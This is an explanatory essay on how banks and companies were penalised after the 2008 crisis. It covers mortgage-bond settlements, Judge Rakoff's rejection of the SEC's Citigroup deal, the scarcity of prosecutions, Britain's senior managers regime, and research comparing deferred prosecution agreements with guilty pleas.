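Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, collapsed the same month after years of scandals and losses. Its rival UBS bought it for about 3 billion Swiss francs, less than half its market value at the last close. Oddly, some creditors did worse than the shareholders, who kept the proceeds of the sale. The Swiss regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses in a crisis.

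Credit Suisse's top executives received no bonuses for 2022. The Swiss government then ordered the bank to cancel or cut the bonuses it still owed to its three highest levels of management, and some of the bankers challenged the order in court. The cuts had little effect on bonuses that executives had already collected in better years.

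## Fines, settlements and the few prosecutions after 2008

The losses of 2008 came from the market rather than from legal penalties, which came years later and fell mostly on banks that had survived. American authorities and investors collected well over $100 billion from these banks, but courts sent almost none of their senior staff to prison.

### A very large bill, several years late

The main accusation was that banks told investors that the home loans bundled into their bonds met certain lending standards, when the banks' own checks showed that many did not. Merrill Lynch, for example, paid outside firms to examine samples of loans, and in one pool as many as 55% had serious defects. The Justice Department (2014) quotes a consultant at Merrill who was left to "wonder why we have due diligence performed" if Merrill was going to use the loans anyway.

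*Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020) puts the banks' public settlements over such bonds at $137 billion or more. The table lists six settlements with the Justice Department and its partners, including one that UBS signed after Griffin's count.

| Bank | Date | Announced total | Paid in money | Help for borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | November 2013 | $13.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
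| Citigroup | July 2014 | $7.0 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Bank of America | August 2014 | $16.7 billion | $9.7 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | April 2016 | $5.1 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Deutsche Bank | January 2017 | $7.2 billion | $3.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| UBS | August 2023 | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | None |

Only about $31 billion of the $50 billion in the table was cash. The rest was help for borrowers, such as reduced debts or new loans. This help cost the banks less than its face value, since some of the debts they forgave would never have been repaid in full and a new loan can earn a profit. Democracy Now!'s *Bank of America Likely to Pay Far Less Than $17 Billion* made this objection when the Bank of America settlement was announced.

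JPMorgan could easily afford its settlement. The bank made a profit of $21.3 billion in 2012 (Associated Press, 2013), so the $9 billion in cash was about five months' profit. The full $13 billion settlement was about 6% of the bank's market value at the time. In the earlier example, a company that expected to survive a disaster and pay a settlement of 5% of its value had almost no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

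Delay further weakened the penalties. The Justice Department (2013) penalized JPMorgan for bonds issued before 2009, after an investigation that covered 2005 to 2008, and UBS settled about sixteen years after its mortgage business collapsed. If a bank expects to earn 10% a year on its money, a $10 billion penalty due in seven years is equivalent to paying about $5.1 billion today. A manager who expects to have left by then may lose nothing.

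Many of the shareholders who paid had not owned the business that did the harm. Much of Bank of America's settlement concerned Countrywide, a mortgage lender, and Merrill Lynch, both of which it bought during the crisis. A pension fund that bought Bank of America shares in 2012, for example, helped pay for what Countrywide had done before the crisis. JPMorgan's settlement covered Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, which it had also bought, as well as its own bonds. A buyer can offer less for a company to allow for such claims, but JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns over a weekend and had little time to work out what they might be.

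All these payments were small compared with the damage. Griffin cites a government estimate that the crisis cost more than $22 trillion, so the $137 billion the banks paid was about 0.6% of the total. The estimate counts the fall in house prices as a loss, although prices had been inflated, and mortgage fraud didn't cause the whole crisis. If fraud caused a tenth of the damage, the banks paid about 6% of the harm it did.

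Griffin thinks fraud played a large part in the disaster. Between 2007 and 2010, house prices fell by an average of 44.6% in Californian postcodes where lenders with a record of misreporting made more than 15% of the loans, and by 5.4% where they made less than 3%. He warns that this comparison doesn't show causation, though he thinks other tests suggest it. He also discloses that he has consulted for prosecutors and owns a company that is suing banks over mortgage fraud. If he is right, deterring a fairly ordinary kind of fraud would have made the disaster smaller, even if no banker foresaw it.

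### A judge refuses to sign

The best-known dispute about these penalties concerned a much smaller case. In 2007, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, Citigroup created a $1 billion fund of mortgage investments and told buyers that an independent adviser had chosen them. Citigroup had helped choose many of them, expected them to do badly, and bet against them. It made about $160 million, and the investors lost more than $700 million.

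On October 19, 2011, the SEC sued Citigroup and proposed a settlement the same day. Citigroup would give up its $160 million profit and pay $30 million in interest and a $95 million penalty, $285 million in total. It would also tighten its internal controls for three years. The SEC accused Citigroup only of negligence, and the bank would neither admit nor deny the allegations.

The settlement included a court order, so a judge had to approve it. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, refused in *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* (Rakoff, 2011). He wrote that he could not tell whether the terms were fair because nobody had proved or admitted any facts. He also thought the deal treated the investors badly, because it said only that the SEC "may" pass the money on to them and gave them no admission to rely on if they sued Citigroup themselves.

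Rakoff called the $95 million penalty, about three days of Citigroup's 2010 profit, "pocket change" for a bank of its size. The order would also have barred Citigroup from breaking the same rules again, but the SEC had not enforced such an order against any financial institution for at least ten years.

He contrasted the case with a similar one from 2010, in which Goldman Sachs had made only $15 million but paid a $535 million penalty. Leaving out interest, Citigroup gained $160 million from its deal and paid $255 million when it was caught. A bank that repeated the deal many times on those terms would make money overall unless the SEC caught it more than 63% of the time. On Goldman's terms, a 3% chance of being caught would be enough to make the deal unprofitable.

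Both the SEC and Citigroup appealed, and in March 2012 the appeals court put the case on hold. Since neither side wanted to defend Rakoff's decision, the court appointed a lawyer to do it. Meanwhile, the SEC took Brian Stoker, a Citigroup employee who had worked on the fund, to trial before Rakoff. The jury cleared him in July 2012 but attached a note urging the SEC to keep investigating the industry.

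The appeals court overturned Rakoff's refusal to approve the Citigroup settlement on June 4, 2014. The D&O Diary's *Second Circuit Vacates Judge Rakoff's Rejection of SEC's Citigroup Settlement* (2014) quotes the court's reasoning: "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism." Under the ruling, a judge should check that a settlement is fair and reasonable, but can't demand proof of the allegations or insist on an admission. Rakoff approved the settlement two months later in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc* (2014), but feared that such agreements would now face "no meaningful oversight whatsoever."

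The appeals court had a practical point, because a regulator that must prove every case at trial will bring fewer cases, and each offender is then less likely to be caught. If the SEC could win four settlements for the cost of one trial, the penalty at trial would have to be much larger to deter equally well. But Rakoff's complaint about the size of the penalty had little to do with admissions, and the appeals court's standard gave judges little power to act on it.

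### Settle, pay and deny it

Rakoff lost in court but probably changed the SEC's policy for a while. In June 2013, its new chair, Mary Jo White, announced that the agency would demand admissions in some cases. Bank of America had to admit wrongdoing to the SEC in its 2014 settlement. According to NDTV's *JPMorgan says 'mea culpa' in $13 billion settlement with US*, JPMorgan's finance chief told investors that the bank had admitted facts but no violation of the law in that earlier settlement.

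In May 2026, the SEC abolished its 1972 rule against settling with defendants unless they promised not to deny the allegations in public. Its reasons included saving resources and matching the practice of most other federal agencies (Newsfile, *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions*, 2026). The SEC can still demand an admission as part of a settlement, or settle without one. It will not enforce the promises that earlier defendants made, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026).

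A company can therefore pay the SEC a penalty and announce the next day that it did nothing wrong. Rakoff had criticised the old rule in 2011 because it stopped defendants from disputing claims that the SEC had never proved. But the change may weaken deterrence, because the managers in Simpson and her co-authors' survey were deterred by the prospect of business associates learning what they had done, and associates may be less sure of the wrongdoing if the company can deny it.

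### Three crises and their convictions

Kareem Serageldin, a senior trader at Credit Suisse, is usually named as the one banker who went to prison over the 2008 crisis. In 2013 a judge sentenced him to 30 months for overstating the value of mortgage bonds to hide losses from his own bank, not for selling bad bonds or taking risks that endangered the financial system.

Prosecutors convicted many people outside the big Wall Street banks, including brokers, borrowers and officers of small banks. Claims that only one person was convicted leave these cases out. Lee Farkas, who ran the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, received a 30-year sentence in 2011 for a multibillion-dollar fraud that helped bring down Colonial Bank. But none of the chief executives of the largest American banks faced criminal charges over the crisis.

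Prosecutors were far more active after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of American mortgage lenders failed. Griffin writes that more than 1,700 bankers went to prison. UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020), an account of the same research, says only that 1,700 were convicted. Either number is far above the total for the 2008 crisis, though the earlier cases were often easier to prosecute. Many of the accused owned or ran small lenders and had taken money from them, for instance through loans to themselves or their friends. A jury can understand that more easily than a dispute about how a bank described a pool of 5,000 mortgages.

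Iceland shows that prosecutors could bring cases against the heads of large banks after 2008. After its three biggest banks collapsed within days of each other, the government set up a special prosecutor's office. Courts convicted more than two dozen people, including the former chief executives of Kaupthing and Landsbanki. In the most famous case, Kaupthing had announced that a Qatari investor was buying about 5% of its shares, without revealing that the bank had lent him the money.

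Iceland's convictions were mostly for manipulating share prices or misusing the bank's money, and the country did not make it a crime to ruin a bank. The special prosecutor was also investigating a banking system that had already collapsed, so there was no giant working bank left to protect. Any greater caution among Icelandic bankers since then could have several causes, because the country also imposed strict controls on its banks and on money crossing its borders.

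### Why prosecutors held back

American officials usually said they could not prove intent. Fraud requires deliberate deception, and in a large bank the person who reads the report on bad loans may have no contact with the person who writes the sales document. Early defeats made prosecutors more cautious. In 2009, a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers whose emails seemed to show private worries about investments they praised in public. In 2013, another jury found Countrywide liable for fraud in a civil case, and Judge Rakoff ordered Bank of America to pay $1.27 billion. An appeals court overturned the penalty in 2016 because the government had shown that Countrywide broke its contracts, but not that it had intended to deceive when it signed them.

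This explanation is fairly convincing for chief executives. The evidence that mortgage traders bought houses near the top of the market suggests that many people in the industry believed in the boom, and poor judgment is not a crime. The explanation is less convincing for the people who assembled the bonds. JPMorgan acknowledged that its employees knowingly let some loans that broke the guidelines into the bonds. Prosecutors could perhaps have argued that these employees' bosses had deliberately avoided finding out, which the law can treat as knowledge. In December 2015, the CLS Blue Sky Blog discussed press reports that prosecutors were considering cases against executives who had ignored warnings, but no major trials followed.

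Another explanation is that prosecutors feared a repeat of Arthur Andersen's collapse. The accounting firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, lost clients soon after its indictment in March 2002, and its conviction barred it from auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but little of the firm was left by then. If a big bank lost its customers in this way, it could cause other banks to fail. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them, though he later insisted that no bank was too big to jail.

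Andersen may be unusual, because an auditor's business depends almost entirely on its reputation. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked at publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. But prosecutors chose which companies to charge, and presumably avoided those they expected to collapse. Fear of destroying a bank is a reason not to charge the bank, but it doesn't explain why prosecutors left individual bankers alone, since a bank can replace a trader or even a chief executive.

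Critics have blamed the small number of prosecutions on a lack of effort. Rakoff argued in a 2014 essay in the New York Review of Books that the FBI had moved many of its fraud investigators to terrorism after 2001, and that prosecutors had got used to making deals with companies instead of building cases against people. He said he didn't know whether senior executives had committed crimes, but he thought the official reasons for not charging them were weak. The journalist Jesse Eisinger goes further in *The Chickenshit Club* (2017), which describes prosecutors who had become afraid of losing and who expected to work later for the law firms on the other side.

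In 2014, the Justice Department's inspector general gave some evidence for this view, reporting that the FBI had ranked mortgage fraud as its lowest criminal threat even while the department publicly called it a priority. Griffin notes that many legal claims had also expired by 2011, when an official inquiry published much of the evidence, although prosecutors had ten years to bring charges for some frauds that affected banks.

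Prosecutors may well have been right that they could not convict the heads of the largest banks of fraud. There was better evidence that mid-level bankers knew about the wrongdoing, so lack of effort seems the more likely reason that few of them were prosecuted. Whichever explanation is correct, a banker deciding today whether to misdescribe a loan can see that people who did so before 2008 were very unlikely to go to prison.

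### Did the bankers lose their jobs?

Banks could have punished the people responsible even without prosecutions, and economic theory predicts that banks facing fines would do so. *Do labor markets discipline?* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) tested this by following the careers of people who had created mortgage bonds.

Their main group was the people who had signed official documents for the bonds. Commenting on a draft, Carey (2017) in *Compensation and Risk* puts the group at around 300 people, or roughly 15 for each of the top 20 banks. The researchers also used online profiles to identify others who had worked on such bonds. They compared these people with colleagues at the same banks who had worked on other kinds of asset-backed bonds or elsewhere in investment banking.

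Senior mortgage bankers were about as likely as their colleagues to keep their jobs, win promotion or find good work at another firm. There was also no penalty for people who had signed the bonds with the heaviest losses or the most misreported loans, or whose deals later featured in lawsuits. Junior mortgage bankers were somewhat less likely to stay employed.

Carey found the paper persuasive but had some doubts about the data. Someone banned from finance might delete an online profile and disappear from the sample. The draft measured careers in 2011, after several terrible years for all investment bankers and before the largest settlements. In the published version, Griffin and his co-authors say that delayed punishment probably doesn't explain the result. Formal bans were probably too rare to change it much. Griffin counted 777 orders barring people from American banking between 2008 and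 2012. He could link only 30 to misdescribed loans or to steering borrowers into unsuitable ones, although 469 gave no reason.

The researchers think the most likely explanation is that senior managers had at least tacitly approved of what their staff were doing. If so, fining the bank and waiting for it to punish the culprits was never going to work, because the managers who would have had to punish them had wanted the bonds sold.

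Banks do discipline staff for some failures. *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2016) found that bankers who arrange corporate loans were more likely to leave their jobs after a borrower defaulted or was downgraded. The effect was stronger when the losses were severe or the banker had agreed to loose terms. The bank's later loans also had stricter conditions. Carey suspected that the business cycle explained part of this, since defaults cluster in recessions, when banks with risky loans cut staff anyway.

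The two results are compatible because a banker who makes a bad corporate loan loses the bank's own money, while the mortgage bankers had sold their bad loans to others. On this reading, a bank's internal discipline protects its shareholders but does little for outsiders, unless a penalty comes soon enough for the bank to treat outsiders' losses as its own.

In *External Punishment in Finance*, Hamdi, Kalda and Pal compared finance workers who left their jobs over misconduct with others who were laid off through no fault of their own. Their results suggest that some firms prefer the traits that go with a history of misconduct and pay extra for them. One such trait could be a willingness to bend the rules to close a sale.

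Reputation didn't restrain the banks themselves much better. Griffin describes research on 14,315 mortgage and similar bond deals worth $10.1 trillion, which found that deals from the banks with the best reputations performed worse than those from less respected rivals. Buyers can't judge the quality of very complicated bonds until a crisis comes, so a respected bank can profit for years by selling bad ones. When the crisis came, nearly all the big banks had done this, so customers who wanted to leave a disgraced bank had few others to go to. Most of the large sellers that survived were still the leading banks afterwards.

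### Britain makes managers answer by name

Britain also punished few executives of its failed banks. HBOS, a large mortgage lender, needed a rescue in 2008, and regulators fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who paid £500,000 in 2012. Senior bankers could usually say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them about the problem.

The senior managers regime, which began for banks in March 2016, was meant to remove that excuse. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area they are responsible for, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators don't have to show that the manager knew about the breach.

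Parliament also made it a crime to cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A senior manager is guilty if he took, or failed to stop, a decision that caused the failure, if he knew at the time that it might do so, and if his conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in his position. The offence comes close to punishing the legal but reckless risk-taking that American fraud law does not cover.

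Prosecutors do not appear to have used the British law. That is weak evidence against it, since it applies only after a bank has failed, and Britain has had no failure like those of 2008 since it came into force. A more serious problem is that the manager must have been aware of the danger. If Cayne and Fuld believed their banks were safe, an identical American law would not have applied to them. This requirement might even discourage executives from asking for a frank estimate of the risk, because the estimate would later be evidence that they knew.

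Regulators have used their ordinary powers sparingly. In 2018, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023, they fined Carlos Abarca, the former technology chief of TSB, £81,620 after a failed computer upgrade locked customers out of their accounts. Neither case involved the kind of lending or trading that causes a bank to fail.

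The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. Firms may be reluctant to tell their supervisor that its rules don't work, and the survey didn't measure whether they were taking less risk. Their answers are still plausible, because a manager whose name is on the document has a reason to ask questions before anything goes wrong. In July 2025, the government and the regulators proposed lightening the regime to reduce paperwork.

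In 2016, US regulators proposed but never finalized a rule requiring big banks to hold back a large part of senior executives' bonuses for several years. Public Citizen supported the proposal because executives would forfeit the money if their bank failed or had to pay for misconduct, which would give them a reason to watch one another. Unlike prosecution, forfeiture would not require proof of intent, and it would reach executives who were honestly mistaken.

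### Fines or capital?

Large banks did become safer in one respect. According to the Federal Reserve, the main capital ratio of the biggest American banks rose from 5.5% at the start of 2009 to over 12% at the end of 2015. This ratio compares a bank's capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, with its assets, weighted for risk. But regulators had ordered the banks to raise it, and began testing every year whether each bank could survive a severe recession. The largest mortgage penalties came in the same years and fell on many of the same banks.

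None of these studies separates the two effects. In principle, a study could compare large banks that faced similar capital rules but paid very different penalties. But there were only about twenty big sellers of mortgage bonds, and those that paid the most had often also lost the most in the crash. Those losses alone could have made them cautious. The banks also could not easily have repeated the offence, because investors had mostly stopped buying mortgage bonds without a government guarantee.

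Data on bankers' careers don't settle the question either. Carey reports that a mortgage banker's chances of staying employed were unrelated to the size of the Justice Department's penalty against the bank. But the draft he was discussing measured those chances before most of the penalties were imposed. It shows that the worst offenders had not removed their mortgage bankers on their own by 2011, but it doesn't show what effect the fines had afterwards.

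Britain is a better place to study this because its senior managers regime took effect in stages, covering banks in 2016, insurers from the end of 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. Researchers could check whether each group became more careful once it was covered. Another new law required banks to separate their high-street business from their trading during those years, so the regime's effect would be easier to isolate among insurers and investment firms. The study would have to measure everyday risk-taking or rule-breaking, since so few of these firms fail.

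## What punished firms did next

Cases involving other corporate crimes are a better test of whether punishment reforms a company than the mortgage-bond cases are. For more than twenty years, American prosecutors have settled some cases with guilty pleas and others with deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements, and researchers have followed the companies afterwards. Most of them call both kinds of agreement "DPAs".

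### The argument for a deal

The main argument for deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), made by Arlen and Kraakman, is that a lower penalty gives companies a reason to look for crimes by their own staff and report them. In *Does Conviction Matter?*, Alexander and Arlen add that these companies can supply the evidence needed to convict the individuals responsible. This increases the risk of prison for anyone considering a future crime.

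A little evidence suggests that companies respond to such offers. In 2016, the Justice Department began a pilot programme of lower penalties for companies that reported their own violations of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. *DPA Discounts* (Haugh and McCartney, 2024) quotes figures showing that the department received 30 voluntary reports during the pilot, compared with 18 in the 18 months before it. The theory predicts such an increase, but the numbers are small and other changes could have caused it.

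The prison part of the argument has worked less well. Law professor Brandon Garrett, whose database of corporate prosecutions most of these studies use, found in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of cases that ended in a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA).

Supporters also value DPAs because prosecutors can write reforms into them. Arlen and Kahan (2017), in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, think prosecutors do this too often. They would require reforms only where managers failed to prevent or report wrongdoing because they personally benefited from it or from weak policing. In other cases, a large enough fine should give the company a reason to police itself, and the company probably knows its own business better than a prosecutor does. The banks whose senior managers tacitly approved of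 misdescribing mortgage bonds seem to meet Arlen and Kahan's test.

The remaining argument is that a conviction might destroy the company, as many people believe happened to Arthur Andersen. Public Citizen reports that of the 54 convicted public companies Markoff studied, 37 were still active, 12 had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms, and five had failed. Three of the five failures came more than three years after the conviction, and Markoff attributed all five to ordinary business problems.

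### Guilty pleas and DPAs compared

*Crime and Punishment: Corporate Criminal Prosecution and Corporate Misconduct* (Shirley, 2023) tests whether deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) prevent later offences better than convictions do. The full sample contains 212 settlements between federal prosecutors and US public companies from 2001 to 2018: 127 DPAs and 85 guilty pleas. The main tests cover first settlements between 2003 and 2016.

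Shirley measured how each company's conduct changed after its settlement, then compared the changes at companies with DPAs to those at companies that pleaded guilty. This controls for lasting differences between companies, such as a line of business that attracts bribery, and for trends that affected every company in a given year. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the yearly chance of each kind of trouble. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large between the two groups if the type of settlement made no difference.

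| Outcome | After a DPA | After a guilty plea | Probability of the gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All crimes** | | | |
| Crime that federal prosecutors punished | −14 | +2 | 4% |
| Accounting misconduct that the SEC punished | −8 | 0 | 12% |
| Breach of other regulations | +7 | 0 | 12% |
| Serious correction to the accounts | +3 | +6 | 31% |
| **Financial crimes only** | | | |
| Crime that federal prosecutors punished | −18 | −21 | 89% |
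| Accounting misconduct that the SEC punished | −10 | +8 | Under 1% |
| Breach of other regulations | +9 | +15 | 31% |
| Serious correction to the accounts | +8 | +10 | 44% |

The first row clearly favors DPAs, but the gap disappears among companies that had committed financial crimes. That group had only 18 guilty pleas before exclusions, so the −21 is very imprecise. Still, it doesn't suggest that DPAs worked better.

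The two kinds of settlement also tended to follow different crimes. Prosecutors used DPAs in 38 of 43 foreign bribery cases, while 30 of 34 environmental cases ended in guilty pleas. This difference could explain much of the result in the first row. Shirley's measure marks every year in which a company committed a crime that prosecutors later punished, which seems to include the original crime. A bribery scheme can go on for years, while an illegal discharge may be over in a day. Companies with long-running schemes would show a larger fall once they were caught, even if the DPA had no effect.

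The same problem affects the accounting results. The SEC was involved in 26% of the DPA cases and none of the guilty pleas, so companies with DPAs probably had more accounting misconduct to stop.

Shirley states in the abstract that companies with deferred prosecution agreements were more likely than convicted ones to break regulations afterwards, but the table gives this claim little support. The difference could easily be due to chance, and among financial offenders, violations rose more at the convicted companies. The data also stop in 2018. Shirley estimates that punishment usually comes two to four years after misconduct ends, so the data would miss many new offences by companies that settled in 2015 or 2016.

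If deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) do reduce reoffending, the reforms they require do not seem to be the reason. Of the 127 agreements, 88 required a new or improved compliance programme and 36 required an independent monitor. Neither requirement had a significant additional effect on whether the company offended again.

Shirley cites research by Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, who found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while they had a monitor and more once the monitor had left. This suggests that the companies behaved better because someone was watching, and that their habits changed less than the Justice Department hoped. The finding also fits the Campbell reviewers' conclusion that penalties combined with inspections and other measures work better than penalties alone.

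Investigations and compliance work can cost a firm far more than the penalty. Walmart agreed to pay $137 million over foreign bribery in 2019, and estimated that its investigations and compliance improvements had cost more than $900 million. Competitors that knew of these costs had a reason to avoid a similar case, whether or not Walmart's new procedures prevented any bribes.

### Slower sales and fewer staff

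*The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance* (De Franco, Small and Wahid, 2019), a preliminary study, compared 109 companies that had signed DPAs with 496 that the government had prosecuted. It found that the companies that signed DPAs did worse afterwards than the prosecuted ones. They should have done better if DPAs protect innocent employees and shareholders.

After one year, the shares of companies with deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) had done 15.5 percentage points worse than those of prosecuted companies. After three years, the gap had grown to 21.4 points, and companies with DPAs also had sales growth 11.2 points lower and staff growth 11 points lower.

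These differences look too large for the type of settlement to have caused them. For a company worth $10 billion, 21.4 percentage points would be about $2.1 billion, or 30 times the average penalty under the DPAs in Shirley's sample. Investors also learn about a DPA when the company announces it, so most of its cost should affect the share price within days rather than over three years.

Prosecutors are more likely to offer a deferred prosecution agreement if they think a conviction would seriously harm the company's staff or customers, so they may have chosen companies that were already vulnerable. It's also possible that the agreements worked. A company that won contracts through bribery will probably lose sales if it stops paying bribes, and it may then need fewer people. In that case, slower growth would be a sign of reform.

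### Thirty-eight repeat offenders

Public Citizen counted 535 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements since 1992, and found 38 companies that had faced another federal criminal case after signing one. Of these, 24 received at least one further agreement and 25 pleaded guilty to a later crime (some did both). The Justice Department had punished only seven companies for breaking an agreement. It extended or renewed the agreements of four and prosecuted the other three.

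Public Citizen concludes that the agreements "do not prevent corporate recidivism." The count shows that they don't always prevent it, but it can't show whether they reduce it without data on how often similar companies reoffended after a conviction. In Shirley's sample, which includes guilty pleas, 22 of about 184 companies (12%) settled more than one case.

Size makes the count still harder to interpret, because 36 of the 38 companies had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest. Suppose each employee has a one-in-a-million chance each year of committing a crime that leads to a federal case. Over five years, a company with 200,000 employees would have about a 63% chance of at least one case, compared with 1% for a company with 2,000. The large company would look like a repeat offender even though its employees were just as honest. Companies under a DPA also have to cooperate with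 prosecutors, who may then discover offences that would have stayed hidden at other companies.

A new case may also concern an offence committed before the earlier agreement. Public Citizen lists 12 companies that faced another case before an earlier agreement had expired. One is Deutsche Bank, which signed a DPA in April 2015 over wire fraud and price-fixing. Seven months later, its Swiss subsidiary signed an NPA over tax offences. But the second agreement was part of a programme that the Justice Department set up in 2013 to resolve past offences by Swiss banks, so it is weak evidence of whether the first one worked.

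HSBC is the best-known example of apparent leniency. In December 2012 the bank signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) for breaking sanctions and letting Mexican drug cartels launder money. A report by Republican congressional staff later found that senior Justice Department officials had rejected a recommendation to prosecute because they feared a global financial disaster. Five weeks after the agreement ended, the department gave HSBC a second DPA over currency trading, and the bank paid more than $100 million. The trades took place in 2010 and 2011, before HSBC signed the first agreement, so they aren't evidence that the bank failed to learn from it.

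UBS and Barclays are stronger evidence that a company can sign an agreement and break it. Both signed non-prosecution agreements in 2012 over interest-rate manipulation, and prosecutors later found misconduct in their currency trading. In May 2015, the Justice Department declared both banks in breach.

UBS had to plead guilty to the original interest-rate fraud and pay $203 million, which is the kind of penalty a non-prosecution agreement is supposed to threaten if a firm breaks it. Barclays pleaded guilty to fixing currency prices and paid a $650 million fine, plus $60 million, only about 9% more, for breaking its earlier agreement. Both banks survived their guilty pleas, so the Justice Department could evidently convict a large bank without destroying it, at least when regulators let the bank keep operating.

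A company's promise to obey the law means less if nobody expects much punishment for breaking it. *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* treats breach as an option the company receives when it signs. At first, keeping the agreement is likely to look much better than facing prosecution, but this can change, for example as evidence goes stale and witnesses move on, making a trial less threatening. The option is worth more to a company that believes prosecutors will respond to a breach by extending the agreement.

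### A quarter off the minimum fine

Prosecutors use the federal sentencing guidelines to calculate a range of fines, even if the company will never face a judge. They start with a base fine, which in bribery cases mostly reflects what the company gained. They then multiply it by two numbers, which depend on a culpability score, to get the bottom and top of the range. The score goes up if senior people took part, for example, and down if the company cooperated.

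Haugh and McCartney collected 55 foreign bribery agreements signed since 2011 that were detailed enough to compare the penalty with the range. The penalty was below the range in 44 of them and above it in none. The median discount from the bottom of the range was 25%. A former senior prosecutor told them that negotiators relied on rules of thumb and what "feels right."

The telecommunications company VimpelCom, which had paid bribes to win business in Uzbekistan, got a larger discount than most. Its base fine was $523 million, and its culpability score raised that to a range of $837 million to $1,674 million. VimpelCom agreed to pay $460 million, 45% below the minimum and less than the base fine.

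In total, 16 agreements had penalties below the base fine. If the base fine equals the gain and the company pays nothing else, such a penalty leaves bribery profitable even if prosecutors catch it every time. Haugh and McCartney note that companies may also have to hand over their profits or pay other agencies. But even a company that gives up its whole gain and pays another 88% of it, VimpelCom's proportion, would profit on average unless prosecutors caught it more than 53% of the time.

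Haugh and McCartney also argue that companies get about the same discount however badly they behaved, because the culpability score did not help predict the final penalty. This finding is less convincing. Suppose two companies have the same $100 million base fine, but one has a culpability score of 3 and the other 8. The bottom of the range would be $60 million for the first and $160 million for the second. After a 25% discount, they would pay $45 million and $120 million, so the worse offender would still pay nearly three times as much. The statistical test could easily have missed this effect because it treated the score as adding to the base fine, while the guidelines multiply the base fine by a number based on the score.

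A standard discount is a bigger problem for the theory behind DPAs, because a company has little reason to report itself if it can get the same discount by waiting. But for most of the later years in the study, the official maximum discount was 50% for companies that reported themselves and 25% for those that cooperated only after prosecutors had found them. The discounts may cluster around 25% because most companies waited.

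### Who stops doing business with an offender?

A penalty may matter less to a company than the customers it loses afterwards. To estimate this loss, researchers measure how far the share price falls when investors hear about an offence, after allowing for movements in the wider market. They then subtract the fine and other legal costs, and treat what remains as damage to the company's reputation. If a company's value falls by $300 million and it pays a $50 million fine, the reputational loss is $250 million. (Some of that may be profit that the company can no longer make illegally.)

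In *Settlement agreement types of federal corporate prosecution in the U.S.* (2017), Kolaric, Flore and Schiereck found that share prices rose when companies settled criminal cases between 2001 and 2014. They suggest that investors were partly relieved to see the uncertainty end. Coffee took similar reactions as a sign that cash fines are too small, but the price may already have fallen when the investigation became public. In *Stock Price Response to Non- and Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2015), Kaal found the largest effects where an agreement led to something like a merger, but the sample was small.

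In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that polluters' share prices fell by about as much as their legal penalties would explain, which suggests that customers and suppliers did little to punish them further.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied financial firms and listed companies in Britain. British regulators usually announced a case only after deciding the penalty, so investors learned about the offence and the fine together. On average, the reputational loss was almost nine times the fine, but it occurred only when the company had wronged its customers or investors, not when its misconduct had harmed other people.

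Alexander and Arlen explain this by noting that customers, suppliers and lenders change how they deal with a company if its crime suggests that it could harm them too. A bank that cheats its clients therefore loses business. But a paint factory that poisons a river may still make good paint, so its customers have little reason to leave, and the people harmed downstream have no business to withdraw if they never bought from it.

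Reputation does least to deter harm to outsiders, which is also the harm that limited liability leaves uncovered. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reputation to prevent catastrophes. There is a partial exception, because Alexander and Arlen note that a crime can also reveal poor management, which customers may worry about for their own sake. After an accident at a nuclear plant, customers of the company's other plants might ask what else it had neglected. Even so, shareholders' combined losses from fines, damages and departing customers cannot exceed the company's value.

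Alexander and Arlen use the same reasoning to argue that a conviction should damage a company's reputation no more than a DPA over the same facts. In both cases the company usually admits to an account of the crime, which trading partners can use to judge the risk. Government agencies can often exempt a convicted company from a ban on contracts, or ban a company that has not been convicted. The argument seems sound for business partners who read the documents, but less certain for an executive's friends and colleagues, who may react more strongly to the word "guilty" than to an agreement they have never heard of.

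### What prosecutors offer now

The Justice Department has made its settlement terms more generous since the bribery agreements in Haugh and McCartney's study. In January 2023, it doubled the maximum fine reduction for companies that cooperate without reporting themselves, from 25% to 50%. Companies that reported themselves but did not qualify for a declination (a decision not to prosecute) could get a reduction of 50 to 75%. The official who announced the change promised that 50% would "not be the new norm."

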